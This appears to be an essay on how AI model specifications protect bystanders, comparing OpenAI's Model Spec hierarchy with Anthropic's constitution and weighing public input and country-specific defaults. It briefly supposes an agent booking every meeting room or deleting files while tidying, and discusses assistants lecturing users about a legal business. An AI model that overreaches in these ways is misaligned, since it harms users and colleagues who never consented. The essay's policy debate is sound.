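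OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) includes an example in which a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and an answer that first raises ethical questions about selling tobacco counts as a violation. Tobacco kills many of the people who buy it, and their smoke harms others. The example suggests that an assistant should help with a legal business without objecting on behalf of the people that business may harm.

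There is a reasonable argument for this. A society decides through its laws which businesses to allow, and an assistant that lectured every user whose plans might hurt someone would be insufferable and often wrong. But the law does not settle smaller conflicts, such as who gets the meeting room or how harshly to describe a sister in a family quarrel. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new Spec's example of an angry email that the user might regret sending. The assistant can point this out and help the user reflect, which may well spare the recipient. But the reason given is the user's likely regret, which does not apply to a user who would enjoy having sent the email, even though the recipient would be just as hurt.

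Anthropic's approach relies less on ranked rules. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the current constitution in January, describes it as "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". The company uses the constitution in training and explains at length in it what it intends and why. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. If that is right, Claude's treatment of a landlord depends more on how well the model has absorbed a general concern for people, and outsiders will find it harder to predict from the text. A rule is easier to check, but it helps only in the cases its writers anticipated.

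The phrase "Anthropic's vision" also attributes the document to the company. The 2023 experiment showed that a company could train a model on a constitution drawn from public votes, but the announcement describes the values as Anthropic's own. OpenAI gives the public more explicit credit. In March 2026 it wrote that many changes to the Spec had come from public feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. According to Constantin, it has also asked people where they disagree with the October version. However, OpenAI credits the public only in general terms and does not attribute the treatment of bystanders to public input. The disagreements OpenAI highlighted in its 2025 study were mostly about what users may read or write.

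### Which protections can a user switch off?

A default protects bystanders only if the user can't remove it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* divides instructions into five levels of authority. Mowshowitz reports that this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the newer version.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation | Avoiding direct physical harm to people |
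| System | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | Instructions for a particular app |
| User | Users and developers, if they say so explicitly | Objectivity |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication | Avoiding swear words |

The most serious harms to bystanders fall under the root rules, which no user instruction can override. The public also has the least influence over these rules, since they are at the top of the hierarchy and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher rules. In effect, the public may choose within limits the company sets. This fits the argument that a majority should not be able to vote away somebody's basic protection, provided the company has set those limits well.

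Smaller harms have less protection. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects (the unintended results of an action) from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but cites an assessment generated by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The new Spec also has a root rule that the model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test.

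The side-effects instruction protects both users and other people. An agent that deletes files while tidying a folder harms its user, who can reasonably be allowed to accept that risk. But if an agent books every meeting room to save its user time, it harms the user's colleagues, and the user can't consent for them. A company could therefore let users switch off the protections meant for themselves, but not those meant for other people.

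Developers may know things that the assistant does not. A legal aid service might build an app for tenants and check every tenancy agreement and photograph before the assistant writes anything. The assistant would then have no reason to ask for the same evidence, so the service should be able to turn that request off. An app that advertises aggressive letters and checks nothing has no such justification. It seems fair to let developers relax a protection for bystanders when they replace it with another, although the model's maker would need some way to verify that they have.

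### One default for many countries

OpenAI's 2025 study looked for preferences that participants shared, and the company expects it may later offer several defaults for people with different values. With a single default, users and bystanders can find out what to expect, and the company has only one set of rules to test. But the participants all read English and about a third lived in the United States, so the preferences they shared may not be common elsewhere. Earlier surveys give some reason for caution because they found differences between countries, though these were often differences in how strongly people held a preference.

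The scoring rule from Anthropic's experiment shows how demanding worldwide agreement can be. With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs about 85 percent approval in each to reach 0.723. If the researchers had applied the same rule to 19 countries as separate groups, it would have needed more than 98 percent in every one of them, because

$$0.723^{1/19} \approx 0.983.$$

Almost no statement about a real conflict would pass. A company could instead require a fixed level of approval, such as 60 percent, in each country, which doesn't become stricter as more countries join.

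People may also agree on a default but not on who should enforce it. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, participants in Asia tended to trust AI companies more and government less, while Europeans leaned towards public institutions. Europeans might therefore want a regulator to enforce a rule for deposit letters, while people in Asia might accept the company's promise to follow the same rule.

In the Stanford forum, participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over a standard one. They wanted the agent to ask users about their norms rather than guess from location or language. Asking users works well for choosing forms of address or what to cook for guests, but it is a poor way to decide how much consideration a stranger deserves, because the stranger may have different norms. If a tenant who has moved abroad writes to a former landlord, the assistant can ask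 the tenant how blunt the letter should be, but the answer also affects the landlord.

OpenAI limits such adaptation in ChatGPT. Under its 2025 rules, local versions may not override anything above the guideline level except to comply with the law, and Mowshowitz found that section unchanged in the new Spec. A survey showing that most people in a country care little about some group of bystanders would therefore not be enough to weaken that group's protection there, but a statute could weaken or strengthen it. Giving legislation more weight than polls seems right where the parliament answers to the people affected. Where it does not, a government could use this legal exception to remove a protection that the bystanders would have voted to keep.
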